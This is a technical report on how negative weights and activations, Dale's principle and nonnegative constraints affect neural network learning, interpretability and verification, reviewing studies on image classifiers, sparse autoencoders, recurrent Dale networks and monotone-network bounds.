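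A network can make a token less likely without using negative weights at its output. The probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so lowering the score of "love" by 2 has the same effect as raising every other score by 2. But GPT-2 chooses among 50,257 tokens (words and pieces of words), so one negative weight would become 50,256 positive ones. These would be much harder to read, even though none would cancel another.

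### Objects and backgrounds

Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce, in *Feature segregation by signed weights in artificial vision systems and biological models* (2026), studied the signs of whole layers in image classifiers. They wanted to know whether ordinary training makes units behave as Dale's principle requires, with outgoing weights of a single sign. Papernotes' summary of the paper, which appears to be machine-written, gives the formula for their "Dale index":

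D = max(p₊, p₋)

Here p₊ and p₋ are the shares of a unit's outgoing weights that are positive and negative. A unit with 300 positive and 700 negative weights has an index of 0.7, and every unit in a Dale network has an index of 1. According to Papernotes, the index starts near 0.5 and rises during training. Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce found that networks with a higher index in their output layer were more accurate on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

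This correlation is weak evidence that obeying Dale's principle helps, because the index ignores the size of the weights. With the usual loss for classifiers, the gradients on one unit's weights to all the classes add up to zero. Plain gradient descent therefore leaves the sum of those weights near its starting value, which is close to zero. About 120 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds, so a unit that detects dog snouts might have a weight of 0.88 to each breed and −0.12 to each of the other 880 classes. Its index would be 0.88 and most of its weights would be negative, although its main effect is to support the dog classes. The correlation may arise because more accurate networks have more units specific to a few classes.

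Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce also removed either the positive or the negative inputs of output units, then looked for images that strongly activated the altered units. According to Papernotes, they removed the largest weights first and searched among the outputs of an image generator. The images lost their objects and coarse structure when the positive inputs were removed, but kept their objects and changed mainly in background texture when the negative inputs were removed. Papernotes reports that this held across 100 classes, and that units had about as many positive inputs as negative ones.

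The method accounts for part of this difference. An image that activates a unit strongly has to contain the features with positive weights and lack those with negative weights. Without the positive inputs, the best image the search can find is one with none of the unwanted features. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how much the network needs its negative weights to classify ordinary photographs. For example, a negative weight from a collar detector might be all that stops the network from labelling a husky as a wolf, but removing it may not change the image that most strongly activates the wolf unit.

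In the middle layers, the channels with the most positive outgoing weights responded to localized, object-like features, and those with the most negative weights responded to dispersed backgrounds. Papernotes gives snouts and eyes as examples of the first, and sky and grass of the second.

The split persisted when networks learned without labels, and it was more pronounced in networks trained to resist small malicious changes to their inputs. Papernotes gives the rank correlation between robustness and the change in image similarity after removing 70 per cent of the total weight of one sign. It is −0.51 for positive weights and −0.52 for negative ones, which shows that robust networks are more sensitive to both kinds of removal, but not that they separate the signs more sharply.

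The split vanished when activations could be negative. According to Papernotes, the activation function was tanh, whose outputs run from −1 to 1. We would expect this result because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so reversing the signs of a tanh unit's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's outputs unchanged. The sign of a single outgoing weight is therefore arbitrary. A ReLU unit has no such symmetry, so a negative outgoing weight always means that increasing the feature lowers the output it connects to.

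The researchers then recorded from neurons in three visual areas of monkeys' brains (V1, V4 and IT) and fitted linear models that predicted the neurons' activity from the features of an image classifier. In these models too, removing positive inputs changed the preferred images more than removing negative ones. But according to Papernotes, the fits used 160 images and 4,096 features. Many different sets of weights would fit so few images equally well, so the signs depend partly on the fitting method. In a more persuasive, direct experiment, clearing the background around a neuron's preferred feature made the neuron respond more strongly, as expected if the background had been inhibiting it.

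### Grammar below zero

Most current language models use smooth functions such as SiLU, defined as z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), instead of the ReLU. SiLU lets some negative values through. For totals of −1 and −4, a ReLU outputs 0 both times, whereas SiLU outputs about −0.27 and −0.07, so the next layer still receives a different value for each total.

Kong, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, tested whether language models use these values. They picked out the neurons whose pre-activations, the totals computed before applying the activation function, deviate most from a bell curve. These "Wasserstein neurons" are unusually good at separating similar inputs. In one such neuron of the model Pythia 1.4B, both words produced negative totals of different sizes in eight of the ten most strongly separated pairs. Most of the pairs involved grammatical words, such as "for"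 and "the".

Kong and colleagues then replaced the negative totals of some of these neurons with zero. They measured the damage by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that a model's predictions leave open. Treating 2 per cent of the neurons in each layer this way doubled the perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and treating 5 per cent doubled that of Qwen3 8B. Treating random neurons had a much smaller effect. The table shows how many of the least unusual neurons they had to treat to do as much damage as treating 1 per cent of the Wasserstein neurons.

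| Model | Least unusual neurons needed, per layer |
|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | About 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | About 35% |
| Qwen3 8B | About 20% |

Even when the overall damage was equal, only treating the Wasserstein neurons caused large drops on grammar tests, in which a model must give the grammatical sentence of a pair the higher probability. In Llama, treating just the first four layers raised the error by 20 per cent on words like "ever", which need a negative context ("nobody has ever", but not "somebody has ever"). On tests unrelated to grammar, treating the larger group of ordinary neurons did more harm, so grammar is unlikely to be just the first ability to fail in any damaged model.

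These experiments concern negative activations, not negative weights, and they don't show that grammar requires negative numbers. Pythia's activation function, GELU, never falls below about −0.17. Adding 0.17 to every activation and adjusting the next layer's biases would make all the activations nonnegative without changing the outputs. The intervention does damage because it erases the differences between negative values, and a network could represent such differences with positive values instead. Kong and colleagues found something similar in OPT, a family of language models trained with ReLU, where the unusual part of the distribution is in the positive range.

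Models trained with smooth activations struggle to recover their full performance when engineers later convert them to ReLU-like activations. Kong and colleagues suggest this may be partly because the models have already learned to use negative values.

### Concepts with two ends

Sparse autoencoders with nonnegative features need two features to represent a concept with two ends, such as positive and negative sentiment, which *AbsTopK* describes as a weakness. A common type, TopK, keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. With k = 2, it turns (3, −5, 1, 0.5) into (3, 0, 1, 0) and loses the −5, which has the largest absolute value. *AbsTopK* proposes keeping the k activations with the largest absolute values instead, which gives (3, −5, 0, 0). One feature learned this way was positive for "man" and negative for "woman".

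The study compared this signed version with two nonnegative ones on six tasks in eight layers across four language models. The signed version came first in 40 of the 48 comparisons, tied in one and lost seven, although the study's text describes it as better throughout. It also did well at steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by changing a feature. On HarmBench, a test of how models handle harmful requests, steering one layer of Qwen3-4B raised the safety score from 17.0 to 81.3 with the signed version and to 78.2 with TopK. The model also lost slightly less general knowledge with the signed version.

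Later studies only partly support the signed version. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, trained both versions several times on the same activations with the same procedure. The signed version was more repeatable on Pythia-160M, where its sets of active features overlapped by 63 per cent between runs, compared with 40 per cent for TopK. This weakens the hope that nonnegativity will make features unique, as it can in NMF. On an image model, however, the overlap was about 52 per cent for both.

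The signed version also reconstructed both models' activations less accurately than TopK, which contradicts the earlier study. It was also worse at removing a misleading correlation from a classifier (0.330 against 0.381), although *AbsTopK* had reported that the signed version did better on that task in every layer. Nelson and colleagues note that the task may favour TopK because it involves switching features off by setting them to zero. Zero clearly means "absent" for a nonnegative feature, but it is the midpoint of a signed feature's range.

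*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the two ends of a signed feature are opposites. Its signed autoencoder had 16,384 features, half as many as a nonnegative one, and reconstructed activations about as well at six places in two language models. In some places most of its features were active in both directions, but a blinded audit found that the two ends rarely formed an opposition that anyone could name. For example, one feature had Parent Revolution, an organization, at one end and media owned by Rupert Murdoch at the other.

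The autoencoder was therefore mostly saving space by storing two unrelated concepts in one feature, much as the one-dimensional example of superposition stores two features as x₁ − x₂. Such a feature is polysemantic, and someone interpreting the model would probably prefer two nonnegative features. Wieciech and colleagues did find that signed features have one practical advantage. Turning a single signed feature up or down changed the model's behaviour in both directions, but pairs of opposite nonnegative features failed to do this.

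Even true opposites may need separate numbers. A restaurant review that praises the food and condemns the service might score 0.8 for positive sentiment and 0.7 for negative sentiment. On a single signed axis it would score 0.1, almost the same as a review with no opinion.

### How orderly are the signs already?

The object and background split suggests that ordinary training can produce signs with a readable pattern, which a constraint might make stricter. Other papers report similar patterns. *A rotation-equivariant convolutional neural network model of primary visual cortex* (2018) predicted the activity of many neurons from 16 shared features. For 11 of those features, more than 90 per cent of the nonzero weights had the same sign. *Bag of Dims* recognized 175 categories of words in a language model by counting how many dimensions had the expected sign. The method ranked a word from the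 category above one from outside it 97 to 99 per cent of the time, and reversing a category's signs suppressed the concept. This code uses negative values as much as positive ones, so a nonnegative layer would need a different code.

Other evidence suggests that most signs are not orderly. Sakai and Ichikawa (2026) report that across several kinds of network, most weights keep the sign they had at random initialization, and the resulting tables of signs look statistically random. In a Dale network, every column of such a table would contain a single sign, which is far from random. Where their result holds, a Dale constraint would have to create order rather than strengthen an existing pattern.

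A sign constraint would also break up some circuits that are already readable. InceptionV1's early curve detectors excite detectors of similar curves and inhibit detectors of opposite ones, so their outgoing weights have both signs. A Dale network could compute the same thing with two copies of each detector, one excitatory and one inhibitory. A nonnegative-weight network could not use the inhibitory copy, so it would need another way to tell the curves apart.

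## Do networks that obey Dale's principle learn well, and are they easier to read?

A Dale network can keep separate excitatory and inhibitory copies of a detector, but training still has to find the right weights. Researchers have mostly studied this problem in recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and feed their own activations back in:

hₜ = φ(Whₜ₋₁ + Uxₜ + b)

Here xₜ is the input at step t, φ is the activation function, and W contains the recurrent weights, which carry activity from one step to the next. The usual construction, W = QD, gives a "column network", in which the weights in each column of W all have the same sign.

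Li and colleagues trained column networks and ordinary ones on four tasks: adding two marked numbers in a sequence, recognizing handwritten digits row by row, predicting the next word of newspaper text, and classifying a picture after a short delay. The column networks did worse on all four, and their results varied more from run to run.

### Why column networks learn badly

The sign rule forbids many networks, but it appears to explain only part of the gap of 2.3 percentage points between the error of column networks and ordinary ones on the digits. When Li and colleagues let the weights of a column network change sign during training, its error fell by only about 1 point. Freezing the sign of every weight in an ordinary network raised its error by 0.7 points.

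Li and colleagues attribute most of the gap to the singular values of the starting weights, the factors by which a matrix stretches activity along a set of perpendicular directions. A recurrent network applies the same matrix at every step, so large factors can make activity and training signals explode, and small ones can make them vanish. An ordinary network's singular values start in one cluster, while those of a column network are scattered and include some very large ones.

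A two-unit network shows where the large singular values come from. Suppose an excitatory unit has a weight of 1 to both units and an inhibitory unit has a weight of −1 to both, so each row of the weight matrix W is (1, −1). If the excitatory unit's activity rises by 1 and the inhibitory unit's falls by 1, each unit's total input rises by 2, and the change doubles in length. At the next step the two rises cancel. W reduces any signal to zero in two steps, so its eigenvalues (the factors by which it scales directions that it doesn't turn) are both zero, yet its largest singular value is 2.

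The effect grows with network size. In a network of 100 units, half excitatory and half inhibitory, whose weights have an average magnitude of 0.1 and follow the exponential distribution that Li and colleagues used, the averages alone produce a singular value of 10. The random variation around them produces none above about 2. Researchers usually rescale the starting weights to control the largest eigenvalue, but that can leave a very large singular value.

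To test this explanation, Li and colleagues transplanted singular values from one kind of network to the other while keeping the directions. Giving an ordinary network a column network's singular values raised its error on the digits by about 1.5 points. The opposite transplant lowered a column network's error by about 2 points, although these results varied a lot between runs.

Transplanting singular values also changes the individual weights, so a column network that receives an ordinary network's singular values probably starts with both signs in the same column. Its improvement therefore doesn't prove that a true Dale network could do as well. D only reverses the signs of whole columns, so W has exactly the same singular values as the nonnegative matrix Q. For all of these values to be equal, no two columns of Q could have nonzero entries in the same row, and each unit could have only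 one outgoing connection. This extreme case suggests that column networks should learn better when many of their connections are missing.

Li and colleagues also found a way to predict how well a column network will learn. If sᵢ is each singular value's share of their total, the measure is

H = −(1/log N) Σ sᵢ log sᵢ

where N is the number of units. H is 1 when all the singular values are equal, and 0.47 for a pair of values such as 9 and 1. Column networks that started with a higher H made fewer errors after training, and small networks with a high H beat larger ones with a low H. A shortage of inhibitory units lowers H, since each of them then needs large weights to balance the excitation.

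### Inhibition that subtracts the average

Before this explanation existed, Cornford, Kalajdzievski and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to live with Dale's principle*, had already built Dale networks that learned as well as ordinary ones. Their "Dale's ANNs" (DANNs) are the networks with inhibitory units between the excitatory layers. Eyono, Levenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Inhibitory normalization of error signals improves learning in neural circuits*, write the calculation for one layer as

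hᴵ = Wᴵᴱh

z = Wᴱᴱh − Wᴱᴵhᴵ

h′ = ReLU(z + b)

where h and h′ are the activations of successive excitatory layers and hᴵ holds the activations of the inhibitory units.

The starting weights make inhibition subtract the average excitation from each unit's total. Suppose two excitatory units have incoming weights (3, 1) and (1, 1), and the previous layer's activations are 1 and 2. The units receive excitation of 5 and 3. Each inhibitory unit starts with the average of the two lists of weights, (2, 1), so its activation is 4. Subtracting 4 from both totals leaves 1 and −1.

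The subtraction turns the weights (3, 1) and (1, 1) into net weights of (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so every column now averages zero. This removes the part of the matrix that produced the singular value of 10 in the 100-unit example. Li and colleagues found that recurrent DANNs have much the same singular values as ordinary networks and learn just as well. On the digits, they learned just as well even with a single inhibitory unit.

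DANNs also need adjusted training steps for some inhibitory weights. One inhibitory unit can affect a whole layer, so an ordinary step may change the output too much. Cornford and colleagues scale these steps using the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive a model's predicted probabilities are to each weight.

This way of making Dale networks learn relies, at least at the start of training, on the same kind of cancellation that makes ordinary sums hard to read. If 100 inputs are all active at a level of 1 and their excitatory weights average 0.1, each unit receives excitation of about 10. With exponentially distributed weights, that figure typically varies by about 1 from unit to unit. Inhibition subtracts 10, which leaves a total with a typical size of about 1, a tenth of the excitation.

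A DANN with one inhibitory unit might still be easier to follow than an ordinary network. All the input to a unit is excitatory except for one contribution, which always comes from the inhibitory unit.

A network can also subtract in ways that its weights don't show. Many networks use layer normalization, which subtracts the average of a layer's totals from each total and then divides by the spread of the totals. Eyono and colleagues trained networks to classify pictures of clothing that varied in brightness. With layer normalization, networks without inhibitory units did about as well as those with them.

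The normalization replaces inhibition by letting one unit lower another even though every weight is positive. Subtracting the average, 4, turns totals of 5 and 3 into 1 and −1. If only the first total rises, to 7, the average rises to 5 and the second total becomes −2 before the division.

Eyono and colleagues then trained inhibitory units to do the normalizing themselves. One group subtracts, as in a DANN, and a second group, hᴰ = Uᴵᴱh, divides:

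z = (Wᴱᴱh − Wᴱᴵhᴵ) / √(Uᴱᴵhᴰ)

These units normalized the activity, but the networks were as accurate as networks with layer normalization only when the researchers also subtracted the average from the error signals used in training. Eyono and colleagues acknowledge that the dividing pathway does not strictly obey Dale's principle, because some of its weights can start out negative.

### How closely can a Dale network imitate an ordinary one?

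Dale's principle rules out nearly all possible wiring diagrams. If each connection among 15 neurons can be excitatory, inhibitory or absent, there are about 10³² times as many diagrams without the constraint as with it. *The computational and learning benefits of Daleian neural networks* (Haber and Schneidman, 2022) examines how much this limits what networks can do.

The study compared how 5,000 random Dale networks and 5,000 unconstrained ones, each with ten spiking neurons, responded to the same stimuli. For a typical unconstrained network, the network with the most similar responses was a Dale network about half the time. This would have happened much less often if Dale networks could produce only a narrow range of responses.

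Haber and Schneidman next trained Dale networks to imitate particular unconstrained ones. They measured the remaining difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 bits when two distributions of responses are identical and 1 bit when they don't overlap. The average difference was 0.0005 bits for a single stimulus and 0.006 bits for a set of 30. At 0.006 bits, an observer would need about four seconds of activity to tell the networks apart. Randomly changing the original network's weights by about 25 per cent produced a similar difference.

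An unconstrained network trained to imitate the same target for a single stimulus came within 0.00003 bits. The Dale networks' error was about 17 times as large, though still tiny. The targets were random networks that performed no task. Most tests used only ten neurons, though Haber and Schneidman also got close imitations in a different model with 100 neurons.

The trained Dale networks had fewer substantial connections than the unconstrained ones. They could also learn nearly as well when training adjusted only features of whole neurons, such as the overall strength of a neuron's incoming or outgoing connections, instead of every connection separately. This would make it easier to describe what training had changed. With three numbers per neuron, describing the changes to a network of 100 neurons would take 300 numbers, compared with 9,900 if each connection needed its own. But a reader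 would still have to understand the random wiring that training started from.

Abel and Ullman (2026), in *Learning in Deep Networks under Dale's Constraint*, use pairs of outputs instead. Each unit of their network is a small circuit with two nonnegative inputs, x₁ and x₂. In the simplest version its outputs are

y⁺ = max(x₁ − x₂ − θ, 0)

y⁻ = max(x₂ − x₁ − θ, 0)

where θ is a threshold that is never negative. With θ at zero, inputs of 5 and 3 give outputs of 2 and 0, and swapping the inputs swaps the outputs. Inhibitory neurons exist only inside these circuits, and all the connections between layers are excitatory. Training signals also travel as pairs of nonnegative numbers. Abel and Ullman prove that the resulting weight changes can equal those of backpropagation, the standard method of training networks, if the forward and backward connections match.

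They report substantially higher accuracy than comparable ordinary networks on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs. The improvement may come from the extra information each layer receives rather than from the sign rule. An ordinary ReLU unit outputs zero for every negative total, while the pair passes on the size of any total, positive or negative.

This design is attractive because people interpreting the network would always know where to look for subtraction. They could treat x₁ as the evidence for a feature and x₂ as the evidence against it. But we can't tell from accuracy on photographs whether people could use the network this way.

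### Letting training choose the signs

In most Dale networks, each unit is excitatory or inhibitory from the start. Dale's backpropagation, a training method that Aishwarya Balwani and colleagues published in 2025, resets any weight that crosses zero and also prunes, or removes, connections. A speaker at the neuroscience meeting CNS 2026 in July presented exponentiated gradient, a training rule that keeps every weight's sign. It multiplies weights by positive factors, as Lee and Seung's updates do for non-negative matrix factorization, so it never needs to reset them. The speaker reported that it also produces many weak connections and a few strong ones, as in the brain.

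Wang and colleagues let training choose which units are excitatory in a recurrent network called EISep. (This group is not the one that developed non-negative contrastive learning.) Each unit has two trainable numbers, m⁺ and m⁻. During training, its sign is

e = tanh((m⁺ − m⁻ + noise) / 0.2)

The noise comes from Gumbel-Softmax, a standard technique for gradually training a choice between categories. When m⁺ and m⁻ are equal, the unit is as likely to be excitatory as inhibitory. When m⁺ is larger by 5, the unit is excitatory more than 99 per cent of the time. Dividing by 0.2 usually keeps e close to 1 or −1, and the same e applies to all the unit's outgoing recurrent weights. A penalty pushes each unit towards one sign, which is fixed after training.

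The sizes of the weights come from a table W₀, which starts with random values from a bell curve centred on zero:

W = ReLU(W₀)D

The ReLU sets the negative half of W₀ to zero, so about half of the possible connections are missing at the start. This gives the network a smaller initial spectral radius (the size of its largest eigenvalue) than earlier Dale networks had.

Wang and colleagues tested networks of 64 units on 20 related tasks from neuroscience. In each task, the network receives noisy signals and a rule, and must respond left or right, or sometimes withhold a response, according to the rule. Some tasks require choosing the stronger signal, others require responding in the opposite direction, and several require remembering a signal during a delay. The table shows average accuracy in per cent, first with each network's usual starting weights and then with all networks rescaled to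 the same initial spectral radius. Adam is a training method that adapts the step size for each weight, and SGD is plain gradient descent.

| Network | Usual start | Same spectral radius |
|---|---|---|
| EISep | 97.0 | 97.5 |
| Ordinary | 96.5 | 97.1 |
| DANN, SGD | 83.4 | 85.4 |
| DANN, Adam | 75.0 | 82.0 |
| Column network, SGD | 71.0 | 67.3 |
| Column network, Adam | 61.1 | 78.2 |
| Dale's backpropagation | 80.6 | 85.6 |

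EISep and the ordinary network perform about equally well. When Wang and colleagues gave the ordinary network starting weights like EISep's, it also reached 97.1 per cent.

The low scores for DANNs are surprising, because Li and colleagues found that they performed as well as ordinary networks. One reason may be that the main comparison trained every network at the same learning rate, 0.01. The learning rate sets the size of the training steps, and EISep does well with large ones. DANNs trained with Adam kept their accuracy above 80 per cent over an even wider range of learning rates than EISep did, but those rates were lower. DANNs can therefore probably score higher than the table shows.

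EISep had a clearer advantage when the training target kept changing. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues trained networks on four of the tasks in turn and repeated the cycle ten times. Two tasks required picking the stronger signal and two the weaker one. EISep forgot less than ordinary networks, which quickly forgot earlier tasks when trained on the next.

The other test was reinforcement learning, in which networks learn from rewards. An actor network chooses actions, and a critic network estimates how much reward will follow. Wang and colleagues used two simulated control tasks, landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and making a two-legged robot run (HalfCheetah). The table gives the average reward for the best of nine combinations of learning rates.

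| Networks that use EISep | Lunar Lander | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 19.9 | 1,687 |
| Actor only | 10.1 | 2,020 |
| Critic only | 102.6 | 4,332 |
| Both | 133.9 | 3,871 |

Most of the benefit comes from constraining the critic. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because the critic learns partly from its own estimates, which makes its training unstable. Once trained, the system needs only the actor to choose its actions, so an overseer would mainly want to read the actor. But constraining the actor alone helped much less or did harm.

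The HalfCheetah networks also don't obey Dale's principle in the sense that matters for interpreting them. They are LSTMs, recurrent networks whose hidden activations are multiplied by a tanh and can therefore be negative. The largest gain in the table thus comes from networks where you can't tell from a unit's sign whether it excites or inhibits. The smaller recurrent networks avoid this problem because they use softplus, log(1 + eᶻ), which is always positive. When Wang and colleagues replaced softplus with a ReLU, training on the control task became unstable and never settled.

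EISep's advantage was much weaker on three more standard tests: recognizing digits row by row, sorting five numbers, and adding marked numbers in a sequence. Wang and colleagues think the constraint steadies training when the task is unstable but otherwise limits what the network can do. They also found that EISep's lead over ordinary networks grew when the networks had more than 64 units, though they do not know whether this would continue at the size of language models.

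### A circuit for choosing the stronger signal

Wang and colleagues' most direct evidence about readability comes from a simpler task, in which a network receives two noisy signals and has to choose the stronger one. They grouped the units of a trained EISep network by whether they were more active when the first signal was stronger, more active when the second was, or had no preference. Units mostly excited others with the same preference and inhibited those with the opposite one.

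Neuroscientists call this a winner-take-all circuit. If a and b are the activities of the two groups, a simple version updates both at each step:

a ← ReLU(a − ½b)

b ← ReLU(b − ½a)

The two groups' activities start at 1 and 0.8, fall to 0.6 and 0.3, and then fall to 0.45 and 0. The group that started slightly more active has reduced the other's activity to zero, and the network can output a decision.

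Under Dale's principle, no unit can both excite units that prefer the same signal and inhibit units that prefer the other, so each group needs separate excitatory and inhibitory units. This could make the units easier to describe, for example as "prefers the first signal and suppresses units that prefer the second". In an ordinary network trained on the same task, connections within groups looked much like connections between groups.

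But the ordinary network must have some way of choosing, and sorting its units by preference may be a poor way to find it. The criterion for a preference was also very loose. A unit counted as having a preference if its average activity on the two kinds of trial differed by more than a tenth of a standard deviation, so some units in each group may have had almost none.

The diagram also leaves out the weights from the units to the outputs, which can have either sign because EISep constrains only the recurrent weights. An "excitatory" unit can therefore raise one output and lower another. In column networks like those Li and colleagues trained, every weight matrix obeys Dale's principle, including the output weights.

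Wang and colleagues point out that researchers could test a circuit like this one by switching off excitatory or inhibitory units separately. They do not report doing so here, so the evidence for the circuit is a pattern in the weights. *Effect in the spectra of eigenvalues and dynamics of RNNs* (2022) also compared networks trained with and without Dale's principle on the same tasks. It analysed their eigenvalues and overall activity, which can show how a network behaves over time but not which units carry out which step.

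### What a modularity score measures

For the networks trained on all 20 tasks, Wang and colleagues used a score instead of a diagram. An algorithm divides the units into groups, and the score, called signed modularity, compares the connections within groups with what chance would produce:

Q = (excess share of positive weight within groups) − (excess share of negative weight within groups)

Suppose two equal groups have all the positive weights inside them and all the negative weights between them. Half of each kind would be inside by chance, so the excess is ½ for positive weights and −½ for negative ones, and the modularity Q is 1. EISep had the highest modularity of the networks tested, with either of two grouping algorithms. Other networks that obey Dale's principle scored lower, so the principle alone does not guarantee such a high score.

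A network's modularity score depends only on its weights, so it would be the same whether or not the groups matched the 20 tasks. A network could divide neatly into ten groups without anyone being able to say what any of them does. To test whether modularity makes a network easier to read, researchers would have to ask people to explain or predict the network's behaviour using the groups.

Missing connections may also inflate the modularity score. Wang and colleagues tried dividing each network into two to ten groups and kept the division with the highest score. This search can find groups by chance even in random wiring, especially when many connections are missing. Recomputing the score after shuffling EISep's connections would show how much of it came from chance.

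EISep has far more negligible weights than the other networks. Wang and colleagues counted a weight as negligible if it was smaller than a tenth of the standard deviation of the weights' sizes. Setting these weights to zero hardly changed accuracy, so a reader could safely ignore them. This advantage comes mainly from the ReLU in W = ReLU(W₀)D. A negative entry in W₀ gets no training signal through the ReLU, so the half of the connections that are missing at the start stay missing. When Wang and colleagues used the absolute value of W₀ instead, the network still obeyed Dale's principle but was no longer unusually sparse, and its accuracy on the 20 tasks fell to 93 per cent.

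Wang and colleagues also trained EntryEI, a version in which every weight has its own learnable sign. It was about as sparse as EISep but did worse on the 20 tasks, the sequence of four tasks and the spacecraft landing. They conclude that EISep benefits from having one sign per unit, and not just from learning signs and sizes separately.

Another possible explanation is that EntryEI has more noise during training. A network of 64 units has 64 signs to learn in EISep but 4,096 in EntryEI, each with its own noise, and that alone could make learning harder. An ordinary network also lets every weight have its own sign, but it tied with EISep on the 20 tasks. The experiment compared how well the networks performed, so it can't show whether one sign per unit makes a network easier to understand.

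### Activity that follows the task

In the spacecraft task, Wang and colleagues tested whether a network's activity reflected what was happening in the game. They used a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that divides a sequence into a few recurring states, and compared the states it found in the activity with phases such as free fall, braking and touchdown. Fixed rules defined these phases by the spacecraft's position, speed and engines. EISep's states matched the phases much better than those of the ordinary network, whose activity repeated roughly every four steps.

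The agents in this comparison differed in skill as well as readability. At the learning rates used, the pair of EISep networks earned an average reward of 45, the ordinary pair earned −6, and random play earned about −200. The ordinary agent tended to hover near the ground and rarely reached the landing phases. Its activity may have been uninformative because it had learned the task poorly. A fairer test would compare two agents that land equally well.

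An experiment with the four tasks comes closer to what an overseer would want, because it involved changing a network and predicting the result. Wang and colleagues recorded how the weights changed when a network switched from picking the stronger signal after a delay to picking the weaker one. They added this change to the weights of a network that had just trained on picking the stronger signal without a delay. As they added more of it, EISep increasingly picked the weaker signal. This did not work in the ordinary network.

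The edit shows that EISep reuses the same change of weights for related tasks, which could make its behaviour easier to adjust. The edit doesn't require knowing what the individual weights do, and the network had already been trained on all four tasks in earlier rounds.

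## What can be proved about a network with only nonnegative weights?

The case that Dale networks are easier to interpret rests mostly on patterns in their weights and activity. If a network has only nonnegative weights, an auditor can answer some questions about it without interpreting it, because a short proof shows how the output behaves for every input in a range.

### The proof and the two corners

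Take two inputs, x and x′, such that no entry of x′ is smaller than the same entry of x. A unit in the first layer computes

φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where no weight is negative and the activation function φ never decreases. Each product wᵢxᵢ is at least as large for x′ as for x, and the bias is the same for both, so the total is at least as large too. Applying φ preserves this order. The next layer therefore also receives values that have risen or stayed the same, and repeating the argument up to the last layer shows that the output cannot fall. The network is monotone.

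Suppose an auditor wants the lowest and highest outputs over a box, which is a set of inputs where each entry has its own minimum and maximum. Every point in the box lies between the corner with all the minimums and the corner with all the maximums. The output at any point must therefore lie between the outputs at those two corners. Take the small network from the start of this report:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), h₂ = ReLU(x₂)

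y = 2h₁ + h₂

Let x₁ range from 0.5 to 1 and x₂ from 0.2 to 0.8. At the lowest corner, h₁ is 0 and h₂ is 0.2, so y is 0.2. At the highest corner, both hidden units are 0.8, so y is 2.4. These bounds are exact because the network reaches both. A box with 100 inputs has 2¹⁰⁰ corners, but evaluating the network at the lowest and highest corners is still enough.

As in Sill's networks, the designer can reverse the sign for any input that should lower the output, such as debt in a credit score.

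The bounds are exact for the box, but a box may contain inputs that can't occur. If the inputs are shares of a budget, for example, they can't all be at their highest at once, so the maximum for real budgets may be well below the computed one.

### Why other networks are harder to bound

The network y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) always outputs zero. *Verified SHAP* (2026) describes interval arithmetic as one of the simplest ways to bound a network's output. It passes a range of values through each layer instead of a single value. If x lies between 0 and 1, so does each hidden unit. Interval arithmetic then puts their difference between 0 − 1 = −1 and 1 − 0 = 1, because it treats the two units as if they could vary independently, although both depend on the same x.

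Nonnegative weights prevent this mistake. Every lower limit is reached when all the inputs are at their lowest values, and every upper limit when they are all at their highest, so interval arithmetic gives the exact limits. The other sign constraints don't prevent it. The mistake still occurs in ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), even though its activations are never negative and it obeys Dale's principle, since one hidden unit only excites and the other only inhibits.

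A more precise method would account for the two terms cancelling, but no method can be both exact and fast on every ReLU network unless P = NP. *Reluplex* (2017) stated that verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose solutions are quick to check. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2021) found and repaired flaws in the original proof. They also showed that the problem is still hard when each input is limited to an interval and the network has only one hidden layer and one output.

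Their proof turns 3-SAT into a question about a network. Each of the n true-or-false variables becomes an input xᵢ between 0 and 1, and the output is

y = Σᵢ [ReLU(½ − xᵢ) + ReLU(xᵢ − ½)] − Σ꜀ ReLU(1 − t꜀)

For each condition c, t꜀ adds xᵢ for every variable that satisfies c when true, and 1 − xᵢ for every variable that satisfies c when false. The first sum reaches n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1. The second sum then subtracts a positive amount unless every condition is satisfied, so the output can reach n/2 only if the 3-SAT problem has a solution.

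Each hidden unit in this network has only one outgoing weight, so it cannot both excite and inhibit. The inputs have outgoing weights of both signs, but adding a layer with one excitatory and one inhibitory copy of each input would fix that. Verification is therefore NP-hard for Dale networks too.

Even with nonnegative weights, the two-corner shortcut covers only one output at a time. Suppose each 3-SAT variable has two inputs between 0 and 1, p for "true" and q for "false", and an auditor asks whether any input satisfies three requirements:

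- p + q is at most 1 for every variable.
- The sum of ReLU(2p − 1) + ReLU(2q − 1) over all n variables is at least n.
- For every condition, the three inputs that stand for its variables having the wrong values add up to at most 2.

The first two requirements force one input in each pair to be 1 and the other 0, and the last requires every condition to be satisfied. The auditor's question is therefore 3-SAT again, even though all the weights are nonnegative. It is hard because some outputs must be low while another is high.

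These results concern the worst case. The *Reluplex* solver proved several properties of networks with 300 ReLU units each, meant for use on aircraft.

### Sufficient reasons

Monotonicity also makes it easier to explain individual decisions. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, criticizes popular explanation methods because they may produce logically unsound explanations, such as one that fits both an approved loan application and a declined one.

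A sufficient reason avoids this problem. It is a set of inputs whose current values guarantee the decision, whatever the other inputs are. It is minimal if removing any input from the set would break the guarantee. For ordinary networks, *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018) finds such reasons with general-purpose solvers, which can take exponential time.

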